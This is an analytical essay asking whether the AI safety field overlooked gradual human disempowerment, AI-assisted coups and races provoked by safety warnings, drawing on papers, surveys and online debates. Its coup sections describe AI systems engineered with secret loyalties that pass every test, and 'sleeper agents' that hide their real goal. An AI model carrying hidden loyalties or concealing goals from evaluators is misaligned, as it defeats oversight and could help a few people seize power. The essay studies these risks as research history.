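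Records of individual judgements can show whether people were copying each other. If members of a grant panel score applications before they talk, a historian can compare those scores with the final ones. Suppose five reviewers gave an application very different scores, then all rejected it after the most senior reviewer spoke. Their unanimous decision is much weaker evidence than it seems. Reviewers' notes may also show that they turned down an application because another funder had already done so.

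Researchers whom the main funder doesn't pay are a useful comparison. If academics with government grants ignored the hypothesis too, the funder's preferences are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though both groups may have read the same essays. A historian could also look at sudden changes in funding, such as by checking whether work on a hypothesis stopped when the FTX Foundation collapsed, without any new evidence against the hypothesis.

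How neglect ends can also suggest whether deference or funding caused it. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a small piece of news can break a cascade, whereas conformity based on rewards or punishments tends to survive small shocks. Researchers who took up a hypothesis soon after one modest public result had probably been following each other. If several strong results changed nothing until a funder offered money, the obstacle was probably funding.

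## Were gradual loss of control and AI-assisted coups overlooked before 2025?

In 2025 researchers began serious work on two hypotheses that critics often say the field had overlooked. One is that people could gradually lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. The other is that a few people could use AI to seize power. Both ideas had been in print for years, so the dispute is about how much work they deserved and when it should have started.

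### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well much of the time partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or refusing to buy things. It puts more weight on the fact that these systems can't run without people. Companies need workers, and the wages they pay give other companies a reason to make what workers want. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI did most jobs better and more cheaply, money would stop flowing mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers need.

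Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have to keep enough of them content. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes and can ignore their citizens more easily. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might behave the same way, and if machines also did its policing and fighting, it would have no human police or soldiers who could refuse an order.

Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. That limit would no longer apply if AI systems could write, select and pass on ideas among themselves.

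Kulveit and colleagues think that using the economy, the state or culture to fix problems in one of the others can backfire, though the three might be expected to keep each other in check. For example, if a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can buy what they need, but they rely for that income on a government that no longer depends on them.

This could happen even if AI systems never disobeyed anyone, because companies and countries that keep people in charge would lose ground to those that don't. People might stay rich while losing influence or, in the worst case, become unable to afford necessities. The early stages could also look like success. In a simple model based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise for a while and then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks. Rising wages are therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis,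 which makes it hard to refute as well as to confirm.

### Who said it earlier?

Kulveit and colleagues trace the idea of gradual loss of control to 2002, when Nick Bostrom included the slow erosion of human values in a list of ways humanity could lose its future. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that made the sudden takeover scenario famous, also describes a civilisation that keeps growing after eliminating consciousness, a "Disneyland with no children". In 2018 the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered whether AI could compete with humans for resources until people could no longer afford the basics.

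*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda for what was then a young field, named four sources of catastrophic risk. One was "value erosion from competition", in which everyone must keep giving up things they value to avoid falling behind. Another was "robust totalitarianism", which covers much of what people now call AI-assisted coups. So both of the hypotheses that researchers took up in 2025 were, in rough form, on a short public list in 2018. In a slide presentation, Dafoe (2019) described joint work with Remco Zwetsloot on "structural" risks, a category separate from accidents and misuse that includes competitive incentives and unclear responsibility.

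The fullest early account of gradual loss of control is Part I of *What failure looks like*, an essay the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published in March 2019. Part II is about AI systems that seek influence and then suddenly break down together. In Part I, Christiano argues that machine learning is good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, and much worse at pursuing what people really want, such as less crime. As institutions in his scenario rely on it more, police forces lower the crime figures by hiding failures and suppressing complaints, and companies raise profits by manipulating their customers. People get richer for a while, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

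Christiano noted that none of these concerns were new. In a December 2021 interview with AXRP (2021), an AI safety research podcast, he compared the process to taking on 100 billion employees. He said humans can't reverse the change after that, because almost everyone doing anything in the world doesn't want them to.

Part I differs from the 2025 hypothesis in an important way. Christiano presented loss of control as something that happens if people fail to make AI systems try to do what their users intend, while Kulveit and colleagues think it could happen even if every system tried to do so. Andrew Critch and David Krueger came closer to this view in 2020, when they urged researchers to consider the side effects of many AI systems interacting. In 2023 Critch and Stuart Russell described very nearly the 2025 hypothesis, a "production web" of automated companies that trade mainly with each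 other and have no commercial reason to protect people. Krueger also co-wrote the 2025 paper, so it wasn't an independent discovery.

Some of these people were very worried. In 2024 Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control to AI and die out as a result, in addition to the other risks from AI.

The field had heard of the idea, since well over a hundred later posts and comments on its online forums link to Christiano's essay. But judging by their titles, perhaps half a dozen of those from 2019 to 2021 were mainly about whether the essay's argument was right, including a critique in December 2019 and an attempt to clarify the scenarios in September 2020. The rest seem to mention the essay in passing. Titles are a crude guide, and the list misses academic work and private discussion, but the pattern suggests that many people knew of the idea and few researched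 it.

### What researchers believed in 2020

It is unusual to have a record of how likely a field thought a neglected hypothesis was, but there is one here. In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett wrote to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They reported the results in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). The researchers had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They then estimated how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause:

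- a single hostile AI that quickly becomes able to dominate the world, which the survey called "Superintelligence"
- Part II of Christiano's essay
- Part I of Christiano's essay
- a war between humans that AI made worse
- deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war

The median estimate for each was between 10% and 12.5%. The median for "other scenarios" was 20%, and the researchers who described the scenarios they had in mind mostly named dangers that nobody had written about publicly.

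These medians hide a lot of disagreement. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10% or less. Respondents also had low confidence in their own answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 6 (complete certainty).

The survey had other weaknesses. One commenter pointed out that its definition could include a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett agreed that this was unclear and described the results as signposts. They also asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. For a little-studied scenario, this may have left mostly respondents who already found it interesting.

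Even so, the surveyed researchers rated the scenarios about equally likely, although "Superintelligence" had received far more scrutiny than the others. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, who worked in the field themselves, pointed out this mismatch in June 2021 and called for more work on the other scenarios.

How much work would have matched these beliefs? The probabilities all assume that a catastrophe happens, but this doesn't affect the division of people among scenarios, because the chance of a catastrophe multiplies all of them equally. In a field of 135 people, with six categories of scenario and an 11% share for Part I, the allocation rule with logarithmic returns would give Part I about 14 people if research on every scenario were equally useful, and about three if research on Part I were only a quarter as useful as the rest. The actual output, a handful of essays over two years, looks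 more like the spare-time work of a few people.

A defender could reasonably argue that a quarter is too generous. In the survey's version of Part I, humanity permanently loses "some influence over the future", which is much milder than extinction. Many researchers may also have thought that ordinary alignment research already addressed this scenario.

### Did people expect AI to arrive too suddenly?

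In a 2021 online question-and-answer thread with Christiano, someone asked why people had written so few concrete accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe. The reply offered several guesses. Any detailed story is almost certainly wrong, and it is demoralising to publish something an expert will immediately see is incoherent. Such stories also take a lot of work, and it isn't clear what anyone would do with them. Many of the people most interested in the future expected very fast progress, and may have felt there was less to say about it and that others had already said most of it.

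Only the last guess explains the imbalance in the survey. The others would discourage work on every scenario, including a sudden takeover. Someone who expects a hard takeoff has a specific reason to ignore gradual disempowerment, because AI would become overwhelmingly powerful before it had time to spread through the economy. Christiano assumes in his essay that AI is in fairly wide use, and grants that this becomes less likely the faster AI improves.

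Ignoring the gradual scenario therefore made sense under the assumption. Whether this was a shared blind spot depends on whether people had examined the assumption, and some clearly had. Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued about it in 2008, and Christiano had based a well-known essay on rejecting it. In the survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since joining the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett warned that this may only mean that other dangers now seemed more likely to come first. Even if so, researchers' beliefs had moved away from the scenario that still got most of the attention.

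This makes the neglect in 2021 look more like a delay than an oversight. Researchers had started to doubt their earlier expectation of a sudden takeover but hadn't yet changed what they worked on. Such a delay is normal for a year or two but would be harder to excuse after five.

### Is gradual disempowerment a separate danger?

Some researchers still doubt that gradual loss of control is a separate risk. When "Gradual Disempowerment" came out, Ryan Greenblatt commented that the failure it describes isn't plausible if developers can cheaply align each AI system with its designers' intentions. People could then ask trustworthy AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and what to do about it. On this view, people lose control only if the AI systems are misaligned, which is the danger the field has always worked on, or if someone uses obedient systems to take power. Greenblatt did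 worry about such a takeover, but thought it called for different precautions.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that knowing about the problem isn't enough. A company might learn from its AI adviser that automation is weakening everyone's influence, and still lose its customers if it stops automating. Countries face the same pressure from their rivals. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether good advice would help people coordinate. Such advice could make treaties easier to design and cheating easier to detect, but it could also help each side evade what they had agreed.

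Another dispute is whether people might keep control if they still own the companies and the land and can live off the profits. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that ownership may not be enough, since England's landed aristocracy was rich when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But many aristocratic families stayed comfortable after losing influence, which slightly weakens the example as support for the pessimists. The analogy with oil states has a similar problem, because Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions. However, Norway still needed its citizens to run the country.

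If the critics are right, research on alignment and on coups already covered most of the danger, and the field was right to give gradual disempowerment low priority as a separate topic. Their main argument was available by 2019, when Christiano's essay tied Part I to a failure of alignment. But if the field relied on this argument, someone should have checked it. Whether people with good advisers can coordinate is partly a question about institutions and history, so a few researchers could have started studying it without waiting for better AI.

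### Judging the neglect in 2014, 2021 and 2024

At the end of 2014, neglect was reasonable. The field had money for about 25 people, and the published versions of the idea were brief remarks about the distant future.

June 2021 is a closer call. There were at least 135 researchers, they had rated the scenario closest to this hypothesis on a par with a sudden takeover, and the survey had noted the gap. They also had material to study, because much of the 2025 paper relies on older work. Political scientists had been writing about oil states since at least 1987, and Charles Tilly had explained in 1990 how states' need for taxes and soldiers made them more responsive. Someone only had to ask what would happen if that need disappeared. The hypothesis didn't warrant a large team in 2021, but two or three people should have been working on it steadily, so leaving it to occasional essays was a small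 mistake.

By the end of 2024 the field had roughly 1,000 people, enough that ignoring the hypothesis would have been hard to justify, but the field wasn't ignoring it completely. Kulveit's group at Charles University in Prague, which studies the alignment of complex systems, announced itself in June 2022. In 2024 Atoosa Kasirzadeh published an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a shock causes a collapse. "Understaffed" describes the situation better than "overlooked", and if Greenblatt is right, even "understaffed" is too harsh.

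### A coup with nobody to refuse orders

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs help. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the government running, and most people have to go on working. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how AI could remove this need. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots.

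They describe three ways in which such systems would make a coup easier. The most obvious is that leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey only them. For example, an army might rush to buy robot soldiers during a crisis and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots could then carry out an illegal order from the head of state.

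AI systems could also have secret loyalties. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of the staff with obedient AI systems. The head could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her, and that generation would do the same to its successors. Eventually the army buys systems that pass every test but are still secretly loyal to the company's head. Successful coups have sometimes needed only a few battalions, so the plotters wouldn't have to control every military AI system.

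Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems. If AI automates AI research, the leading company could pull far ahead of its rivals, and its executives could have millions of expert assistants that nobody else can use.

An AI-assisted coup doesn't require misaligned AI. Alignment research makes AI systems do what someone wants, and that person could be a dictator. This sharply distinguishes the hypothesis from gradual disempowerment. If alignment research succeeds, Greenblatt's argument gives people less reason to worry about losing control gradually, but more reason to worry about who controls the obedient AI systems.

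### From Caplan to Dafoe

The economist Bryan Caplan had asked a closely related question in 2005, when he previewed a book chapter on the economics website Econlib. He wondered whether totalitarian regimes had been short-lived by nature or by luck. He thought their survival depended mainly on succession, since a new leader may not share the old one's beliefs. Mao's successor Deng Xiaoping, for example, relaxed controls and moved China towards a market economy. Caplan thought totalitarianism would be among the most important global catastrophic risks if future dictators solved this problem. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that a dictator could do so by using AI systems to keep pursuing the same goals far into the future.

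In a chapter he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would appear within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that is only about 0.1% for any twenty-year period. The chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection that Bostrom co-edited and that also contained Yudkowsky's chapter on the dangers of AI. Anyone who read the whole book came across both ideas, though combining them took some imagination when no AI system could hold a conversation.

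Dafoe's 2018 research agenda warns that lie detection, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons could shift power towards "elites and especially leaders". One sentence also makes the core of the 2025 argument, that autonomous weapons could let a dictator repress people without the consent of military officers, who have historically been one check on leaders. Dafoe wanted researchers to study these trends and propose safeguards.

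The 2025 report goes well beyond this, and researchers could have started on some parts of it much sooner than others.

| Part of the 2025 hypothesis | Had Dafoe stated it in 2018? | What researchers needed to study it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems obey one leader | Yes, for autonomous weapons | Histories of coups and of soldiers who refused orders |
| AI systems have secret loyalties | Not in the passage on repression | Models capable enough to hide a goal |
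| A few people have exclusive access | Partly, as a shift of power towards leaders | Information about who controls AI companies |

### What OpenAI's founders knew

Some people building AI also worried about dictatorship, but they said so in private. In a 2016 email, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk complained about rival company DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes the email.

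A year later, Musk's colleagues had the same worry about him. OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing power, and its leaders were negotiating with Musk about creating a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control, though he said his control would shrink quickly as the board grew. On 20 September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Sam Altman that the plan could give Musk absolute power over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human abilities. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk broke off the talks nine minutes later.

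The public saw none of this for years. OpenAI (2024) published the full exchange in December 2024, in a blog post attacking Musk's lawsuit against the company. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation, reports that other messages came out through the lawsuit. OpenAI had an obvious interest in choosing emails that made Musk look bad, so they are poor evidence of who behaved well, but much better evidence that people at the top of the company were familiar with the idea in 2017.

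They are no evidence that outside researchers should have known about the discussion. Outsiders have to answer for what was public, mainly Dafoe's agenda.

In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman gave part of the reason the insiders' concern led to so little research. They admitted that they had been careless about what control of AGI would mean for the world, because taking their own success seriously had seemed "so hubristic". They compared themselves to AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI. This is an unusually clear account of a blind spot, written at the time by the people who had it, but it covers only two people and a few months in 2017, so it can't show what the rest of the field assumed.

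They also treated the danger as a problem of company structure. They objected to Musk's terms, and OpenAI rejected those terms. That was probably more useful at the time than a paper would have been, but it only dealt with one man at one company. Musk worried about DeepMind's founder, and Sutskever and Brockman worried about Musk. While each of them saw the danger in a particular person, they had little reason to pay anyone to study the general problem. Company leaders may also be reluctant to commission research on how company leaders could seize power, although the emails contain no direct evidence of this.

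### How good are the excuses?

The best excuse for the neglect in the early years is that there were few researchers. The field had money for about 94 people in 2016 and probably wasn't much larger in 2018, and only some of them worked on politics. Dafoe complained that scholarly attention to the whole subject was "negligible", and his agenda covers topics from unemployment to nuclear war. With so much work undone, it was reasonable to give coups only a few paragraphs in a list.

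Many researchers also believed that misaligned AI was the greater danger. In the 2020 survey, the median respondent gave the three scenarios about misaligned AI a combined 50%. The survey didn't ask about coups by name. The closest scenario was misuse, at 10% to 12.5%, and the share for coups was presumably smaller, since misuse also includes things like AI-designed weapons. That is a good reason for more people to work on misalignment, but not for nobody to work on coups. As in Shah's pandemic example, a 50% chance that misaligned AI ends humanity anyway only halves the value of other work.

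People sometimes express this belief by saying that misalignment comes first, as though preparing for coups could wait until misalignment was solved. By then it might be too late. If a company discovered how to make AI systems reliably obedient, its leaders could use the discovery at once, while rules, audits and outside supervision take years to set up.

Expecting very rapid progress seems to have discouraged work on AI-assisted coups as well, with much less justification. Dafoe describes the questions about domestic politics in his agenda as less relevant if AGI arrives within ten years. That makes sense for slow changes in public opinion or inequality, but much less for coups, since Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think rapid progress would increase the danger by letting one project get far ahead of all the others. People who expected a hard takeoff had a sound reason to ignore gradual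 disempowerment, but they should have worried more than others about who would own the winning system.

Another excuse is that there was little to study before capable models existed. This is convincing for secret loyalties, because nobody in 2018 could have done useful experiments with "sleeper agents", the models researchers have now built that hide their real goal until they get a chance to act on it. The excuse is unconvincing for the rest, since many of the safeguards proposed in 2025 are ordinary checks on power, such as buying military systems from several suppliers and limiting how many of them one person can command. Dafoe also believed that extreme systemic risks could emerge from the AI technology of the time, given more data, sensors and computing power (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*).

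Political scientists' earlier work on coups also does little to excuse the neglect, because someone still had to extend it to machine soldiers. A safety researcher could have spent a few months studying that work, or paid a specialist to extend it.

The most deliberate defence comes from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on which problems to work on. It didn't overlook the broader danger of a totalitarian state that lasts indefinitely. Its overview *Stable totalitarianism* says that advanced AI might make such a state possible, and that this falls short of the very biggest problems only because it seems less likely than some other catastrophes. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* adds that progress looks hard, since such regimes have usually fallen to war, resistance or failed succession, which individuals can do little about. Another version of the profile says 80,000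 Hours wasn't sure what work on the problem would look like.

These specific reasons justify a lower rank, but the claim about progress depends on how one frames the problem. A researcher would find it hard to bring down a dictatorship, but much easier to suggest that an AI company audit its models for hidden loyalties. Once Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar asked how a coup would happen inside a company, an army or a government, they could list steps for each to take. Nobody in 2018 or 2021 seems to have spent long enough on the question to find this out.

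### How the verdict on coups changes

Neglect was clearly reasonable in 2008, because Caplan's probability estimate was low, AI was weak, and only a handful of people worked on AI safety.

Neglecting the hypothesis was still defensible in August 2018, when Dafoe published the agenda. The allocation rule would give a hypothesis with a 3% weight about two people in a field of 100. It is a pity that one or two researchers didn't spend a year on Dafoe's sentence about military officers, but a careful group with the same information could have chosen other topics from the agenda.

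By the end of 2024 the neglect was hard to defend. Capable models existed, a few companies dominated the field, and the core of the argument had been public for six years. The same rule would assign about 29 of 1,000 people to such a hypothesis. In April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar still described some of the most worrying implications of advanced AI as understudied. They had a reason to stress how new their subject was, but the earlier record supports their claim.

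This verdict is less certain than it may look, because nobody had published an estimate of how likely an AI-assisted coup was. A group that gave the hypothesis a weight of 0.1% could reasonably have ignored it, even in a field of 1,000 people. But that figure would have been hard to justify after Dafoe named robust totalitarianism as one of only four sources of catastrophic risk.

### How much work do they get now?

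Some researchers now take both hypotheses seriously, but there is no reliable count of how many people work on either. 80,000 Hours estimated that between $10 million and $100 million was spent on problems "somewhat related" to stable totalitarianism, and stressed that the figure was uncertain. Most of that spending probably has little to do with AI-assisted coups. At $70,000 a person, even $10 million would pay for more than 140 people, which seems too many for a subject that specialists called understudied in 2025.

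Counting only the people who use the hypothesis's name would be too strict, since work on detecting hidden sabotage also helps against secret loyalties. Less of the existing alignment research helps prevent gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure AI's share of the economy, track how many important decisions companies leave to AI, and work out how to keep whole institutions serving people, but few of these tasks resemble ordinary alignment research. They wrote that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

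Suppose about 30 people now work on each hypothesis, which is only a guess. In a field of 1,100, that would be about right for a hypothesis with a 3% weight. If gradual disempowerment deserved the 11% that researchers gave in 2020 to the hypothesis most similar to it, it should have about 120 people, and the field would still be neglecting it.

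## Could the AI race and the wide release of AI have been foreseen?

Gradual disempowerment and AI-assisted coups are claims about what AI could do to people. Critics also accuse the field of misjudging what people would do about AI. They usually have one of three hypotheses in mind:

- Warnings about powerful AI would draw others into building it.
- Companies would sell general-purpose AI in steps and connect it to the internet while it was still far from superhuman.
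- Voters and governments would act on the danger if someone persuaded them to.

The last of these describes an opportunity more than a danger, but a field can neglect opportunities too. By 2026 there was some evidence for all three, so anyone judging the neglect has to be especially careful about hindsight bias.

### How warnings recruited builders

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to the investor Peter Thiel, whose fund backed the company. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, both worried about AI risk, launched OpenAI in 2015. Altman had written to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In 2021 a group of safety-minded researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic.

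Some of these cases fit the hypothesis better than others. According to an article cited by Wei Dai, Legg first came across the idea of AGI in a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000. But Yudkowsky didn't yet believe that AI was dangerous, so he was promoting it rather than warning against it. OpenAI is a clearer case because its founders gave the danger as a reason for starting it. But Richard Ngo now thinks that Musk and Altman mainly wanted power, in which case the warnings gave them more of a justification than a motive.

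Warnings can backfire even if most people who hear them respond well. Suppose a book persuades 100 readers to work on safety and one billionaire to start a company that hires 1,000 engineers to build AI. The book has then led ten times as many people to build AI as to make it safe. A warning's effect therefore depends heavily on whether rich and ambitious people hear it.

### "But in 2010? 2006?"

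The question of who could have predicted this came up in an online argument in November 2025. The argument began with *The problem of graceful deference* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025), an essay by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had worked at MIRI. He calls Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the existential risk from AGI, but thinks Yudkowsky's early influence led the field to put too much effort into technical research and too little into "social victory", meaning convincing everyone not to build AGI.

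Benson-Tilsen blames a "distributed correlated failure, caused by deference". When people asked him in 2016 why he was working on decision theory, the mathematical study of how an agent should choose, he gave a long argument about understanding possible minds. He now wishes he had said that he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was, and also because it seemed interesting and he knew some maths. People could then have argued with Yudkowsky's reasons instead of with a partly illusory consensus, as in an information cascade.

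Dai replied that Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes had seemed obvious at the time, and listed five:

- Yudkowsky aimed to win by building safe AI first, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to build AI too.
- He thought a small team could win such a race while also carrying the burden of making its AI safe.
- He expected progress on hard problems, including decision theory, to come too quickly.
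- He wrote so confidently that people deferred to him too much, and he didn't discourage them.
- He concentrated on takeover by misaligned AI and neglected many other dangers.

Dai thought anyone planning a career in AI safety could have become an expert on these questions first. Benson-Tilsen answered that any one of these questions could take a whole career, and that he was "just a kid" when he started. Between about 2016 and 2019, he had also told dozens of newcomers to defer less. Dai later accepted that part of the disagreement came from a misunderstanding, since both thought people had deferred too much.

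Another commenter doubted that Yudkowsky's influence had been good, because it drew so many young people into AI. Someone, probably Benson-Tilsen, replied by asking who had predicted this. They said some people might have been saying it by 2015 or 2018, but questioned whether anyone was in 2010 or 2006.

One commenter answered that it was "not an impossible call", and gave the example of Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help create it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of it on the website LessWrong for several years. According to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, the ban drew attention to the idea and other websites spread it. The commenter thought the episode should have taught people that calling something dangerous makes it exciting.

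The example is weak evidence. Banning discussion of an idea is different from openly warning about a technology, and repeating a forbidden story is different from founding a company. The example also dates from the year DeepMind was founded, too late to serve as a warning in that case. The commenter admitted to not foreseeing the problem either, but still called it a strategic error because "reality doesn't grade on a curve".

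### Which of these claims conflict?

Much of this argument consists of answers to different questions.

| Claim | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| People neglected persuasion because they deferred to Yudkowsky | What caused the neglect? |
| Yudkowsky's mistakes were obvious at the time | Was the strategy unreasonable? |
| Nobody predicted in 2006 or 2010 that warnings would recruit builders | Did anyone state the hypothesis then? |
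| An unforeseeable error is still an error | Did the strategy do harm? |
| Yudkowsky was the best strategic thinker on AGI risk | How good was he compared with others? |

A strategy can do harm without having been unreasonable, so the remark about grading on a curve doesn't contradict the demand for an early prediction. Yudkowsky's skill compared with others doesn't show that his strategy was good, because the best of a handful of people may still be wrong. Benson-Tilsen and Dai could also both be right about the field as a whole, because deferring without checking would explain why people missed mistakes that were obvious to someone who did check.

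The conflict is over the first item on Dai's list. Either someone warned before 2010 that trying to build safe AI would inspire others to build AI, or the mistake was less obvious than Dai remembers. Documents with known dates can help settle which is true.

### What Dai wrote at the time

Dai objected early, suggesting in 2004 that the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) might do more good by "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI" and exploring ways to make humans more intelligent. Another of his early proposals was to create more geniuses by cloning or embryo selection, and to try to delay all major AI projects until those geniuses had grown up. He also asked Yudkowsky how anyone would catch his mistakes if he was the only philosopher on the team.

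These statements are good evidence of disagreement with the plan for a small team to build the first safe AI, but none of them says that warnings would attract competitors. The 2004 message even recommends more publicity about the dangers, which would have made the problem worse if the hypothesis is true. Another of Dai's old posts may state the hypothesis, but these passages don't support the claim that it was obvious.

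In a second essay from late 2025, Dai argues that MIRI's plan around 2013 to build a world-altering "Friendly AI" was a bad idea, even if nobody could yet know how hard alignment was. A small team working quickly and in secret could miss hidden problems. In cryptography, experts have found wrong assumptions in security proofs years after they were published. Dai thinks Friendly AI was a much harder problem, and MIRI's plan did not allow for years of scrutiny by thousands of outsiders.

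Some readers doubted that MIRI had really meant to build such an AI itself. The best evidence that it had is a 2013 passage by its director, Luke Muehlhauser, which says that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI. Dai remarked that this had been common knowledge twelve years earlier but was now hard to prove. He acknowledged that his idea of problems that are hard for others to see was new, but said the general point "had been brought up, or should have been obvious". A judgement that something should have been obvious is the kind that hindsight bias distorts most.

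Like Dai, Holden Karnofsky was an early critic. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he wrote that withholding money from the institute would probably serve its mission better than donating, although he found reducing existential risk a promising area for philanthropy. His dissent is more valuable because he came from outside the group. But he mainly criticized the institute and its arguments, not the possibility that warnings would start a race.

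A commenter who defended MIRI distinguished its plan to build Friendly AI from its efforts to make people aware of the danger. The plan probably did little to start the race, since Hassabis was unlikely to fear being beaten by MIRI and DeepMind used very different methods. Raising awareness may well have brought AGI closer, but it also helped create the field of alignment. The commenter still leaned towards raising awareness, because people whose lives are at risk should generally hear about it.

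In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and their letter helped start the American bomb programme. Anyone in 2006 could have hypothesised from this, without any knowledge of AI, that warnings about AI might have a similar effect. The comparison is imperfect, because Einstein and Szilard wanted the American government to support nuclear research, whereas Yudkowsky didn't want rich people to start rival AI companies. Other warnings have led to restraint, and someone in 2006 couldn't have known which effect warnings about AI would have.

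Neglecting the hypothesis was therefore reasonable in 2006 and 2010. Someone could have made the inference, but only a handful of people worked on AI safety, they had no example from AI to study, and nothing quoted in the 2025 argument shows that anyone had made it.

By early 2016 that had changed. DeepMind and OpenAI were public examples, and the writer Scott Alexander had published an objection to OpenAI. The field had money for about 94 people, so one or two of them could have spent a few months interviewing founders and investors about how the warnings had affected them.

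### When safety researchers joined the race

Ngo thinks the later record is much worse. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (Ngo, 2026), part of a series on the past decade of alignment research, he argues that researchers trying to make AI safe became a major force in making it more capable. He calls this "pessimization", the tendency to achieve the opposite of one's stated goals. He had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and he includes his own failures.

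Ngo's main example is the development of ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, pushed OpenAI to train larger language models, partly because he thought safety research needed more capable ones. Safety researchers there also developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. In 2021 several of them worked on WebGPT, a model that could look things up online, partly hoping to make models more honest. A colleague described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT then grew faster than any earlier product and drew many billions of dollars into AI.

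Paul Christiano, who worked on the training method, believes it mattered little to ChatGPT's effect. He thinks a model trained on examples of good conversations would have done about as well. Ngo points to an earlier OpenAI experiment in which people preferred a model trained with feedback to one more than 100 times its size that had only learned from examples. This suggests the method made models much more pleasant to use, but it doesn't show how much longer another company would have taken to release something similar.

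Researchers also defended speeding up AI by saying it would prevent an "overhang", a stock of easy improvements that somebody could later use all at once, causing a dangerous jump. Ngo objects that people applied this argument to whichever part of AI they wanted to speed up, and assumed that something else would slow progress down. If they apply it to algorithms, investment and public interest together, little is left to slow progress.

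Some of this neglect had a social cause. Ngo found very few public discussions before ChatGPT of whether the field should oppose AI companies. When he reread one of them, by Adam Shimi, he discovered that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. His explanation for the recorded vote relies on memory, and one person's fear doesn't show why others kept quiet. But it does show how a published warning can get less attention than its arguments deserve.

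Open Philanthropy also made a deliberate bet when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 in exchange for a board seat for Karnofsky. Ngo estimates that this was more than a fifth of all the donations OpenAI ever received. Asking for a board seat shows that Open Philanthropy had thought about influencing the company, but not whether it had thought equally hard about the money speeding up the race.

The field had studied races in general. Dafoe's 2018 agenda, for example, named competition as a source of catastrophic risk. But the field paid much less attention to its own part in a race. This was a mistake from 2016 onwards, and it became harder to excuse as the companies grew, although correcting it might not have changed much.

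### Was a better route available?

A commenter on Ngo's series offered a simpler explanation for the field's record. Improving AI was easier than aligning it, especially while AI was weak, and telling people about AGI was always going to make some of them want to build it. If no other strategy would have produced more safety for each step towards AGI, the bad result doesn't show that anyone chose badly.

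*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), a reply to Ngo, discusses several alternatives. In one, safety-minded people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have demanded that the companies jointly promise to stop at an agreed level of capability. The companies' actual commitments used different triggers. In its charter, for instance, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to building AGI, but left the details to be worked out case by case.

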